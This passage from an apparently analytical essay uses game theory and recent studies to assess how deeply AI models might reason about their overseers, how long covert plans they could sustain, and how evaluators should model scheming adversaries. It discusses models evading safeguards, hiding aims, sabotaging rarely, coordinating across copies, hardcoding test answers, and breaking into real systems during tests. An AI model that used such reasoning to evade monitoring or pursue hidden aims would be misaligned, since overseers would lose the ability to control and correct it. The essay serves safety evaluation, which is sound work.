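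Quantal level-k has five adjustable numbers, and some of the fitted values oddly implied that level-2 players believed level-1 players were far more careless than they really were. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the fit was approximating a cognitive hierarchy, in which level-2 players expect to meet both level-0 and level-1 players and so expect more randomness than if they expected only level 1. They tried a cognitive hierarchy with quantal response, and it predicted slightly better with only two adjustable numbers, a τ of 1.12 and a λ of 0.20 for payoffs in US cents. These values put a third of people at level 0.

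In the experiments in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009), people's mistakes depended on payoffs, and in some games people systematically underestimated how responsive others were. These results also support accounting for both effects.

An evaluator who accounts only for a model's depth of reasoning, or only for the noise in its choices, can therefore misjudge either one. A careless model that reasons deeply looks shallow under a theory that leaves out noise. A careful model with a mistaken belief about its overseers looks careless under a theory that includes noise but not levels of reasoning.

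In 108 of the 142 games, each player had only three options, which makes deeper levels of reasoning hard to tell apart. Wright and Leyton-Brown checked whether this had lowered their estimate of τ by looking at the four games with more than five options, but the estimate for those was even lower, at 0.22.

### What a level-0 player does

Every higher level builds on what is assumed about how level-0 players choose, even if no actual player is at level 0. Crawford and colleagues regard level 0 mainly as a starting point in the minds of level-1 players. Most researchers assume that level-0 players choose at random. This assumption works well in guessing games but poorly in games where one option stands out.

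Suppose that one person hides a coin in one of four boxes, three white and one red, and another person has a single try at finding it. If level-0 players choose at random, no box is better than any other for level 1, and the theory predicts random choice at every level. If level-0 players favour the red box because it catches the eye, the predictions change completely:

| Level | The hider picks | The seeker picks |
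|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Red |
| 2 | White | White |
| 3 | Red | White |
| 4 | Red | Red |
| 5 | White | Red |

Rubinstein and Tversky ran hide-and-seek games with labels that stood out, and people's choices varied with the labels instead of following the random mixture that equilibrium requires. Crawford and Iriberri explained the results by assuming that level-0 players favour conspicuous places. For games in which one player sends the other a message, Crawford assumed that a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes the message. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, most senders exaggerated in the direction that would help them if they were believed, and most receivers trusted the messages more than they should have.

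Burchardi and Penczynski studied people's starting points directly by having pairs of team-mates discuss a guessing game in writing before choosing. More than half reasoned from some sort of level 0, which for most of them, though not all, was random choice.

A richer model of level 0 can greatly change how deeply people appear to reason. GameNet, an earlier neural network, predicted human choices better than any simple theory, and it did best with every player at level 0. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) proved that GameNet's level 0, which was supposed to be non-strategic, could itself predict what the other player would do and respond to it. GameNet's success with only level 0 players therefore doesn't imply that people fail to reason about each other.

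They then built ElementaryNet, whose level 0 provably cannot do this. For each possible outcome, it combines the two players' payoffs into a single number, such as their sum or difference, before the network processes them. Level 0 can represent a player who follows a rule like "choose the fairest outcome" or "choose the outcome with the largest total", but not one who forms a belief about what the other player wants and responds to it. With a quantal cognitive hierarchy on top, ElementaryNet predicted about as well as GameNet, but without the hierarchy it did no better than the old theory with a random level 0. People therefore do seem to reason about each other.

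ElementaryNet classified a surprisingly large share of people, more than 75%, as level 0, meaning that they chose without predicting what the other side would do. The share was 33% when d'Eon and colleagues fitted a quantal cognitive hierarchy model to the same data and assumed that level-0 players choose at random. Many people who had looked like careless strategists were apparently following rules that didn't involve predicting the other side.

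A language model could follow rules of this kind too. If it avoids a heavily guarded kind of task, it may have predicted what its overseers would do, or it may prefer tasks that look routine. These explanations imply different behaviour when the overseers change their habits, because only a model that is predicting the overseers has a reason to adjust.

### Depth a player has and depth it uses

The levels in these experiments describe how far people reasoned, which may not be as far as they could. Crawford and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, but think people stop early mainly because they expect others to, not because they have reached the limit of their ability. Stopping early would be wise in Nagel's game, where someone able to reason all the way to 0 should still guess about 24 when playing with ordinary people.

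Thinking also takes effort. Camerer and colleagues point out that deep thinkers in a cognitive hierarchy gain almost nothing from another step. In the table of guesses, going from level 4 to level 5 changes the guess by 0.3. They suggest that people may stop when another step isn't worth the effort. If so, depth should depend on the stakes. Suppose one more step would raise a player's chance of winning by five percentage points. With Nagel's prize of $13, that step is worth 65 cents, and many people wouldn't bother. With a prize of $13,000, it is worth $650. Higher stakes could also lead a player to go deeper because they expect more thought from the other side.

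*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites earlier work in which people's depth of reasoning varied with the structure of the game and with incentives. But higher stakes don't guarantee equilibrium play. Crawford and colleagues note that even when large sums lead people to hire consultants, each side would still need to know that the other will follow equilibrium logic.

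A model playing for points in a low-stakes test game has little reason to think further than the game requires, and its token budget may be limited. It could have more reason to think hard about its overseers if it wanted to get away with sabotage. The depth of reasoning it shows in the game is therefore better evidence of a lower bound on its ability than of an upper bound. But if the model stops early because it believes its overseers don't reason deeply, raising the stakes may make no difference until that belief changes.

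### Games that can reveal depth

Researchers often test language models with games that economists designed for people. Descriptions of those games and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may remember the answer. Zhang and Sarkar cite a study in which models did much worse when researchers replaced well-known games with randomly generated ones. In another, researchers changed a familiar game's payoffs, and models kept playing the textbook strategy though it was no longer the right one.

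The other problem is that players at different levels may make the same choice. In the hide-and-seek game above, a hider who picks a white box could be at level 1, 2 or 5. Zhang and Sarkar found this problem in a bargaining game that earlier researchers had used to test models. In a simplified version, two players each claim part of a pool and get nothing if their claims total more than the pool. If a level-0 player claims 7 of 10 items, level 1 claims the remaining 3 and level 2 claims 7 again, so claims alone can't distinguish level 0 from level 2, however many are recorded.

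Zhang and Sarkar therefore require a(j) and a(k) to differ for every pair of levels j and k up to some maximum, a condition they call level-K distinguishability. The maximum is always finite in a game with finitely many options, because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat a choice.

Zhang and Sarkar constructed four games that meet the condition. One is a modified version of the 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012 to study level-k reasoning. Two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player who picks exactly 2 less than the other gets 24 extra points, and one who picks exactly 1 less gets 8 extra. A level-0 player picks 70, the largest guaranteed amount. A level-1 player picks 68, which earns 92 points against level 0. Level 2 picks 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Zhang and Sarkar changed the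 numbers so that the published answer to the original game would be wrong for this version.

A model could answer correctly in this game without reasoning about any other player. Once it has noticed that the answer drops by 2 with each level, it can count down to the level it needs. The answers in two of the other games, an auction and a demand game, follow almost equally regular sequences. Zhang and Sarkar designed the fourth game, Ring 11–20, to prevent this shortcut.

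Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. Picking exactly 3 less than the left-hand neighbour earns 10 more points, and picking exactly 7 more than the right-hand neighbour earns 3 more. A level-0 player picks 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to pick 20 and does best with 17, for a total of 27. By the same reasoning, players at levels 2 and 3 pick 14 and 11. A level-4 player expects both neighbours to pick 11 and does best with 18, which earns 21 points because it is 7 more than 11. Picking 8 would earn 18, and picking 20 would earn 20. From level 0 upward, the picks are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and then the sequence repeats. A model that kept subtracting 3 would pick 8 at level 4, which would show that it was extrapolating.

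### Models that know the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, they described an opponent between level 0 and level 9, so the correct answer required a depth of 1 to 10. In the other, they gave the model only a record of 30 choices by the opponent. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. For the second condition, it uses the least noisy of three kinds of record.

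| Game | Sonnet, knowing the level | Other three models, knowing the level | All four models, using past play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49 | 89–91 | 81–91 |
| Auction | 54 | 88–93 | 10–18 |
| Demand game | 49 | 84–88 | 1–3 |
| Ring 11–20 | 41 | 71–87 | 55–66 |

When they knew the opponent's level, three of the models reasoned accurately far beyond the one to three steps typical of people. Ring 11–20 matters most because extrapolation fails there, and DeepSeek and Qwen still answered correctly about 86% of the time. Zhang and Sarkar also had another model extract each model's stated belief about the opponent from its written reasoning, and the depth implied by that belief almost always matched the depth of the choice that followed.

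Sonnet scored only about 50%, much lower than the other models, but 91% to 100% of its answers were within one level of the correct one. At depths beyond 4, the steps it wrote out were correct, but it typically stopped one short. The wording may have contributed, because Zhang and Sarkar described opponents up to level 3 in ordinary language and the rest by number, and Sonnet's answers began to fall short just where the wording changed. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from that of depth. Either way, a model that carries out eight correct steps instead of nine can still reason many steps ahead, and an evaluator who looked only at the score would underrate it.

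### Models that have to infer it

Zhang and Sarkar conclude from the last column of the table that models are much worse at inferring an opponent's depth from past play, and that the difficulty varies sharply between games. But a good part of the drop in that column probably comes from how Zhang and Sarkar scored the answers.

The records were generated with the quantal response formula, so the opponents made mistakes. But an answer counted as correct only if it was the best response to the opponent's best choice, as if the opponent never made a mistake. This makes little difference if mistakes are rare. Under the formula, a level-3 opponent picks its best number 95% of the time in the modified 11–20 game, but it makes its best bid only 63% of the time in the auction and its best demand only 44% of the time in the demand game. Accuracy was high in the modified 11–20 game, low in the auction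 and close to zero in the demand game.

The auction shows how a good answer could count as an error. Both players bid from 0 to 10 and pay their bids. The higher bidder wins 12 points, and a tie gives each player 6. A level-3 opponent usually bids 3, so the answer that gets credit is 4. But the opponent's mistakes are mostly higher bids, so bidding 4 earns 5.0 points on average and bidding 5 earns 5.9. A model that took the whole record into account would bid 5 and get no credit. This fits the results, in which only 10% to 18% of answers in the auction were exactly right but 78% to 90% were within one level.

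The gap is larger in the demand game. Two players each demand a number from 1 to 20 and receive it if the demands add up to 20 or less. If they add up to more, the player with the lower demand receives 80% of it and the other player receives nothing. The scored answer against a level-3 opponent is 16, which earns an average of 5.7 points, while a demand of 13 earns 9.4. No more than 6% of answers in this game were even within one level of the scored one.

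In the modified 11–20 game at depth 10, the models answered 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar also report this as a failure, but 70 was the better answer. Given how often the opponent doesn't choose its best number, answering 70 earns 70 points and answering 50 earns about 68.

The noisier records lowered accuracy further, and the models' stated beliefs no longer matched their choices. But a high score with a clean record doesn't prove that the model reasons deeply, because it can see which number the opponent usually picks. It needs only one step of reasoning to respond to that number, even if the opponent took nine steps to reach it.

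Zhang and Sarkar also measured how often each model wrote that its opponent was reasoning about the model's choice. Each model was more accurate in the trials where it did this. Sonnet, for example, was right 40% of the time with such a statement and 19% of the time without one. The statements may not have caused the better answers, since a model may be more likely to make them in easier games. Sonnet also made them in only 6% of trials, the lowest rate of the four models, yet its overall accuracy was slightly higher than the others'.

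### Small models in repeated games

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked at whether models change their reasoning as a game goes on. Teo used Qwen 2.5 models in six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They are older than the Qwen model that Zhang and Sarkar tested, and all but the largest are considerably smaller.

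The main experiment was a public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decides how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains from each contribution but the contributor loses 0.6 tokens for every token given. A purely selfish player would contribute nothing in the last round, with no future cooperation left to protect. If everybody foresees this, nobody has a reason to contribute in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round.

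People in an earlier experiment started by contributing about half their tokens and gave 0.91 fewer each round. Average contributions from Teo's models stayed level or rose slightly at every model size. The 32-billion model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, so it was sensitive to the kind of game. But when Teo told it which round was the last, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature setting.

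Teo concludes that these models recall a level of reasoning that suits the general type of game and keep to it, without working anything out from round to round. Part of the evidence comes from asking the models what they would contribute if they knew the others' average contribution. The 32-billion-parameter model adjusted its contribution about as much as people do, so it could respond to others when given this information, but it did not use that ability during the game.

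Contributions in a public goods game, however, depend on a model's preferences as well as its depth of reasoning. A model trained to be helpful may keep contributing in the last round because it prefers to, even if it sees that it could keep the tokens. The instruction-tuned versions of the models, which were trained to follow requests, did start with higher contributions than the versions without that training. Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which larger models did stop cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. It would therefore be unsafe to assume from Teo's results that a current model can't plan back from a known end.

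Teo also had the models play the two-thirds guessing game, and the measured depth depended on the assumed starting point and on how a model's parameters were stored. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, which is less than one step from an average of 50 but exactly two steps from 100, the highest number allowed. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9, which would be ten steps from 50, when Teo compressed its parameters to four bits each, but it guessed about 44.5 with eight bits. An evaluator who had tested only the four-bit version could have mistaken a side effect of compression for exceptional depth.

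Frontier models tend to reason too deeply when they play this game as people would. Teo cites an experiment in which the models guessed around 18, while people averaged 37, which would have made the winning guess among those people close to 25. The models may have overestimated how deeply the people would reason, or they may have recalled that the textbook answer is low.

Teo cites *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia and colleagues, 2025), a study of models in well-known types of game, for the finding that the context in a prompt also changes how models play, even after allowing for model size. Zhang and Sarkar list the same study among those that relied on standard games, which may have appeared in the models' training data. Depth of reasoning measured with one wording of one famous game is therefore weak evidence of how deeply a model would reason in a different situation.

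### A model facing its overseers

The experiments give developers good reason not to assume that current models are incapable of deep strategic reasoning. Models with around 30 billion parameters, far from the strongest available in 2026, can follow a chain of ten best responses if they are given the rules, the payoffs and the opponent's level.

A model doing real work has none of these. Nobody tells it what its overseers would do by default, and the theories suggest that this starting point matters as much as the number of reasoning steps. The model would also have to notice that it was in a strategic situation. No game in these studies tests that, because the prompts tell the model that it is playing a game, and Zhang and Sarkar's also tell it to be a rational player.

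Even a reliable measurement of depth would not tell evaluators how much harm to expect. In the invented case with ten kinds of task, a level-2 model wrongly avoids the weak spot, while a level-1 model targets it because it assumes that its overseers watch all ten equally. An evaluator who raised the assumed level from 1 to 2 to be cautious would, in this case, be assuming a less dangerous adversary.

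The cautious assumption is that the model plays a best response to the actual safeguards. If the safeguards are fixed and the model knows them, it can find that response in one step, without reasoning about what anyone expects others to do. Most control research grants the model this knowledge, as Shlegeris's list does, and in such tests it makes little difference whether the model can reason two steps deep or ten. Depth becomes important if developers want to claim added safety from keeping some safeguards secret or from changing them in response to the model's behaviour. The model must then predict what its overseers will do, and developers who argue that it would predict badly need evidence about its beliefs as well as its depth of reasoning.

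## Planning ahead and keeping to one aim

A model that predicts its overseers well may still be unable to carry out a long plan. To do so, it would have to see how its early steps lead to a distant result and keep working towards that result through many other decisions. The games in which Zhang and Sarkar's models followed a chain of ten best responses test neither ability, because each game ends once the model picks a number.

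### Seeing to the end of a game

Rampal (2020), in *Opponent’s Foresight and Optimal Choices*, used a simple game to study how far ahead people plan. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from an imaginary box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. A player who leaves the opponent with one item therefore wins. Leaving five also guarantees a win, because the opponent must then leave two, three or four, and the player can reduce any of these to one. The player who moves second can always win by removing four minus the number the opponent just removed.

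The right move is the same whatever the opponent believes or does next, so a mistake can't come from misjudging the opponent. The table shows how often people made a mistake. The third column covers 74 people in their first four rounds, and the last column covers all 154 participants over the whole experiment.

| Items left | Right number to remove | Mistakes in the first four rounds | Mistakes in all rounds |
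|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 35.1% | 10.8% |
| 7 | 2 | 35.4% | 12.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 20.8% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0.4% |

People rarely missed the right move with four items left, when it wins almost immediately. With eight left, they had to see that leaving five would win later, and beginners made the wrong move about a third of the time.

Depth of reasoning about others doesn't explain this pattern. No belief about the opponent justifies a mistake here, so in a level-k model only a level-0 player could make one. But a level-0 player who chose at random would be wrong two-thirds of the time whether eight items or four were left. Rampal's model fitted the results better than level-k or quantal response did. In it, each player understands only a limited number of future moves and may be unsure how many the opponent understands.

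People planned further ahead as they gained experience with the game. Over twelve rounds, the share of the 74 people who made a mistake when moving second fell from 36.5% to 5.4%. An evaluator who tests a model on an unfamiliar kind of task may therefore underestimate how far ahead it could plan after some practice.

Rampal also studied how trained players played against beginners. Players could ask to go first or second. Winning earned 500 points for the first player and 200 for the second, and losing earned 50. A player who goes first wins only if the opponent makes a mistake, so going first is worth the risk if the chance of a mistake is at least one in three. Trained players chose to go first significantly more often when they knew that the opponent was new to the game. In the first two rounds against beginners, going first earned an average of 216 points, compared with 194 for going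 second.

In a second experiment, with thirteen items, trained players were not told how experienced their opponent was. They saw only how the opponent had just done in a similar game against a computer that played perfectly, and they were more likely to gamble if the opponent had lost. In both experiments, players in a losing position tended to remove just one item, which kept the opponent as far as possible from the end of the game. Rampal's model explains this when nine or thirteen items remain, because a short-sighted opponent is more likely to make a mistake further from the end. It does not explain why players did the same when five remained.

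The trained players' behaviour therefore depended on how far ahead they planned and how far ahead they thought their opponent planned. An untrusted model might similarly take risks against overseers it considers short-sighted and behave cautiously with others, so its caution in one test would not show how it would act elsewhere.

### How long a task models can complete

The best-known measure of how long a task AI models can complete is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27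 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

This is strong evidence against any safety argument that relies on models losing track of what they are doing after an hour or two. It is weaker evidence about how long a covert plan a model could carry out, partly because the hours measure a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person would need, and a model may work much faster or slower. A model with a 27-hour horizon has not necessarily pursued one aim for 27 hours, and the figure doesn't show whether it could resume the same aim in a new session with no memory of the last one.

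The 50% success rate may also be too low or unnecessarily high for a given plan. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. If it completes 27-hour tasks 50% of the time, it completes tasks of just under nine hours 80% of the time and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. A plan that a single failure would expose needs something like 99% reliability. If failures go unnoticed and the model can try again, 50% is enough, since three independent attempts give it an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Real failure rates may not be constant, so these figures only illustrate how much the useful horizon depends on the consequences of failure.

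A covert plan also makes different demands from METR's tasks. A model working on a coding problem can run the program to see whether it works and has no reason to hide its progress. A scheming model would have to judge how overseers might interpret its actions, usually without being able to check, while doing its assigned work well enough to avoid suspicion.

Models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks don't test deception either, but the results give some reason to expect a shorter horizon for plans that depend on judgement than for plans that depend on working code.

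The number of hours is uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

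Equal growth in a model's time horizon doesn't always mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An evaluator can't assume that a model with twice the horizon could carry out a covert plan with twice as many steps.

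Overseers can read a model's plan only if the model writes it down. A UK AI Security Institute study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that models can solve increasingly hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

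### Whether skill in one situation carries over to another

Planning far ahead is of little use to a schemer that pursues its aim only occasionally. A control evaluation that assumes a consistent adversary assumes that the model behaves similarly across situations, that it keeps to its aim over time, and that its copies act alike. A model could satisfy one of these assumptions without the others.

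Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested the first with people. If a person's level in the level-k model is a lasting trait, their level in one game should predict their level in another. Even if everyone reasons more deeply in some games than in others, the people who reason most deeply in one game should also do so in the next. Participants played four "undercutting games", which the researchers designed and presented as payoff tables, and six two-person guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford.

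People's levels were moderately persistent across the undercutting games, and the ranking of any two players was stable. Across the guessing games, levels did not persist at all and rankings changed. Short quizzes on strategic reasoning and general intelligence mostly did not predict a person's level in either kind of game. Some people changed their strategy when told that their opponent had the best quiz results, but neither their own quiz results nor their levels predicted who would do this.

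The results also depended on how the experiment was run. Far fewer people matched the level-k predictions exactly than in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's original study. Georganas and colleagues think this is probably because the original study gave longer instructions and made people pass a test on calculating best responses. When the researchers changed a guessing game so that one option was best whatever the opponent did, very few people chose it, and overall play hardly changed. Many of these players were probably not calculating best responses at all.

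Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have many rules of thumb and that different situations trigger different ones. Level-k reasoning may be one of these rules, triggered by a table of payoffs or a lesson on best responses.

Earlier studies gave more support to the idea of a lasting trait. In a study by Chong and colleagues, people played 22 games, and their average level in the first half explained 37% of the variation in their average level in the second half. Stahl and Wilson classified 35 of 48 people as stable across two sets of games, but they used a loose standard. They counted a person as stable if play in the second set made it at least 15% likely that the person was still the same type. The games within each study were also fairly similar, so the results could also fit a trait that persists only across similar games.

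In the undercutting games, the overall distribution of levels was very stable from game to game, but individuals' levels were only moderately stable, so the average is easier to predict than the individual. A stable average is useful to a shop with thousands of customers, but a developer that relies on one model needs to predict how that particular model will behave. A level measured in an abstract game is weak evidence of how the model would reason about its overseers while writing software.

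### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Language models might be more consistent across situations than people are, because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a mathematical framework for working out which traits become more common during this process and why. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

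Training on many kinds of task could favor general strategies over tricks that work on only one kind. Suppose a model makes 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one kind of task, a trick that works only there can be practiced up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each such trick can be practiced at most 100 times. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader will reward, can still benefit from all 10,000 attempts, provided that what the model learns about it on one kind of task transfers to the others.

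*Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which a simulated AI sometimes reasons about reward and sometimes doesn't. Each approach has its own skills, which improve faster the more the AI uses them, and either approach can eventually lead to perfect scores. Reward-seeking can therefore win out without being the better method in the long run, if it improves faster early on and each improvement carries over to other environments.

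The result depends on how much learning transfers and on which general strategies are available, because doing what the user intended also works in many environments. A model that consistently seeks reward may pursue high scores on each task with no aim beyond the task, so it isn't necessarily scheming.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the results don't show whether variety of training explains the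 discrepancy.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system that cares about performing well in training and evaluations. For example, models hardcode the answers to tests or play down problems in their work. If this description is right, evaluators have some reason to expect models to pursue good scores consistently. Such models could behave quite differently from the patient saboteur that most control evaluations assume.

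### Keeping to an aim over time

Within a long task, a model may drift or contradict itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and a model's answers average 13. If they scatter with a standard deviation of 4, the squared bias is 9, the variance is 16, and the incoherence is 16/25, or 64%. If the standard deviation is 1, the incoherence is 10%, because the model makes nearly the same error each time.

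Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and models they measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a harmful goal.

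This measure of incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while a model improves. If the squared bias in the example falls from 9 to 1 and the variance from 16 to 4, the incoherence rises from 64% to 80%, although the total error falls from 25 to 5. The model is then far more reliable, despite being more incoherent by this definition. To judge whether a model could carry out a long plan, an evaluator needs to know the size of the variance as well as its share of the total error.

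The experiments also measured failures at tasks the researchers set. A scheming model would be trying to succeed at something else, and its deliberate misbehaviour could look like noise. If it sabotaged one task in a hundred at random, its results on any one task would differ between runs for no visible reason, and part of the harm would count as variance. The results of Hägele and colleagues therefore make it less likely that long tasks bring out a consistent wrong goal by accident, but they can't rule out a consistent goal that a model rarely acts on.

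Real incidents have shown models keeping to an aim too stubbornly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

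The incidents are evidence that models can keep pursuing an assigned goal when they have good reason to stop. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because the testers supplied the goal and a model that believed it was in a simulation had little reason to hide what it was doing. The lack of concealment therefore doesn't show that these models would be unable to conceal something if they wanted to. The incidents also show that a model can do real harm without a covert plan, and overseers would probably find that kind of harm easier to trace.

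### Copies that make the same mistake

Developers can rely less on an inconsistent schemer giving itself away if its slips tend to occur together. Suppose a model makes 40 decisions while trying to hide its aim, with a 2% chance of a revealing slip in each. If the slips are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. If the model instead slips either in every decision or in none, the chance of at least one is only 2%.

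The average number of slips is 0.8 in both cases. Independent slips are spread over many occasions, whereas linked slips come in a single burst, which is rare but would be hard to miss. In an intermediate case, where the 40 decisions fall into ten groups of four and slips occur together only within a group, the chance of at least one slip is about 18%.

The 40 decisions could come from one long task or from 40 copies of the model working at the same time. Copies would probably make the same mistakes, because they have the same parameters and so share any gaps in knowledge and bad habits from training. If one copy wrongly believes that nobody reviews a certain kind of work, the others probably believe it too. Copies also often have the same instructions and tools, and a misleading line in those instructions would affect all of them. If Georganas and colleagues are right that situations trigger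 rules of thumb, copies in the same situation would also tend to follow the same rule.

Other causes of error, such as random sampling, would lead the copies to make different mistakes. Copies also work on different tasks and read different documents, so a confusing detail in one task may mislead only the copy that sees it. Within a single long task, the model rereads its own earlier work, so a false belief it wrote down at the start can produce a series of related errors.

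A developer's uncertainty about how often the model slips has the same effect as linked slips. Suppose a 2% slip rate is an average of two possibilities: an 80% chance that the model never slips and a 20% chance that it slips in 10% of decisions. In the second case, it is almost certain to slip at least once in 40 decisions. The overall chance of at least one slip is therefore about 20%, well below the 55% for a model known to slip 2% of the time, even though slips are independent once the model's true rate is known.

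Evaluators can directly measure how strongly slips within a run are connected if they keep records of whole runs. In 1,000 test runs of 40 decisions each, a slip rate of 2% produces about 800 slips. If the slips are independent, about 554 runs will contain at least one. If a run with one slip has a slip at every decision, all 800 will be in about 20 runs. The average rate is the same in both cases, so a report that gives only the average omits how the slips are spread across runs, which is what the developer most needs to know.

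Errors shared across copies can hurt a scheming model as well as help it. Suppose each of 40 copies makes one harmful attempt with a 1% chance of success. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 33%. If all the attempts succeed or fail together, it is 1%, though a success would then mean that all 40 succeeded. Similarity between copies could also help them settle on a common plan without communicating, and it makes one copy less reliable as a check on another's work, because both may overlook the same thing.

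### Whether the first dangerous models will be careful

Some of this evidence favours assuming an inconsistent adversary, at least for a while. Models might become capable of serious harm before they can pursue a hidden aim steadily. Their strategic skill may depend on the situation, as people's does, and their failures on long tasks may be largely erratic. Such a model might attempt sabotage in one session and report its own misbehaviour in the next. A control evaluation that assumed a perfectly consistent schemer would greatly overstate the risk from this model, and developers could learn a lot from its early mistakes.

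The opposing argument is that if developers train against every sign of scheming they find, including those slips, they will mostly remove the scheming that is easy to detect. A model that still schemes after this training is more likely to be one that hides its aims well. The training would have selected for consistency, even if most schemers started out careless.

Suppose 100 training runs would each produce a schemer, 90 of them careless and 10 careful. Careless schemers cause harm 2% of the time and careful ones 30%, so the average is 4.8%. Developers then detect 99% of the careless schemers and 10% of the careful ones, and make every schemer they detect honest. About one careless schemer and nine careful ones remain. The average chance that a remaining schemer causes harm is about 27%, up from 4.8%, because nearly all of them are careful. The developers are still better off, since the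 expected number of harmful outcomes across the 100 runs has fallen from 4.8 to 2.7.

A control evaluation assumes that the model is scheming. If training has already removed careless schemers, a schemer that remains is more likely to be careful, so evidence that most schemers would be careless is a poor reason to test against a careless one.

Whether the training helps overall depends on how it changes the models. In the example, it made every detected schemer honest. If it instead taught one in ten of the detected careless schemers to be careful, there would be about 18 careful schemers, and the expected number of harmful outcomes would be 5.4, more than if the developers had not trained against scheming. Nobody has measured this proportion for a model with a covert aim of its own.

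The two positions are compatible because they can describe the same model before and after such training. Slips seen before the training show how careless the model was then. If the slips stop afterwards, the model may have given up its aim or learned to hide it, and evaluators can't tell which from the clean record alone.

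## Experiments on defending against imperfect human attackers

Researchers who work on airport security and poaching have tested defences against hundreds of human attackers. Much like an evaluator, a defender can plan for a perfect attacker, try to predict the attacker's mistakes, or limit the damage from those mistakes without predicting them.

### The game of guards and treasures

Most of these experiments use a Stackelberg security game. A defender has too few guards for all the targets, so she commits to a randomised plan for placing them. An attacker watches long enough to learn how likely each target is to have a guard, then picks one target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

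Suppose that a target has a guard with probability x. An attacker who picks it receives a reward R_a if the guard is absent and a penalty P_a, which is negative, if the guard is there. The defender receives a reward R_d if the guard is there and a penalty P_d if not. Their expected payoffs are

attacker: U_a = x × P_a + (1 − x) × R_a

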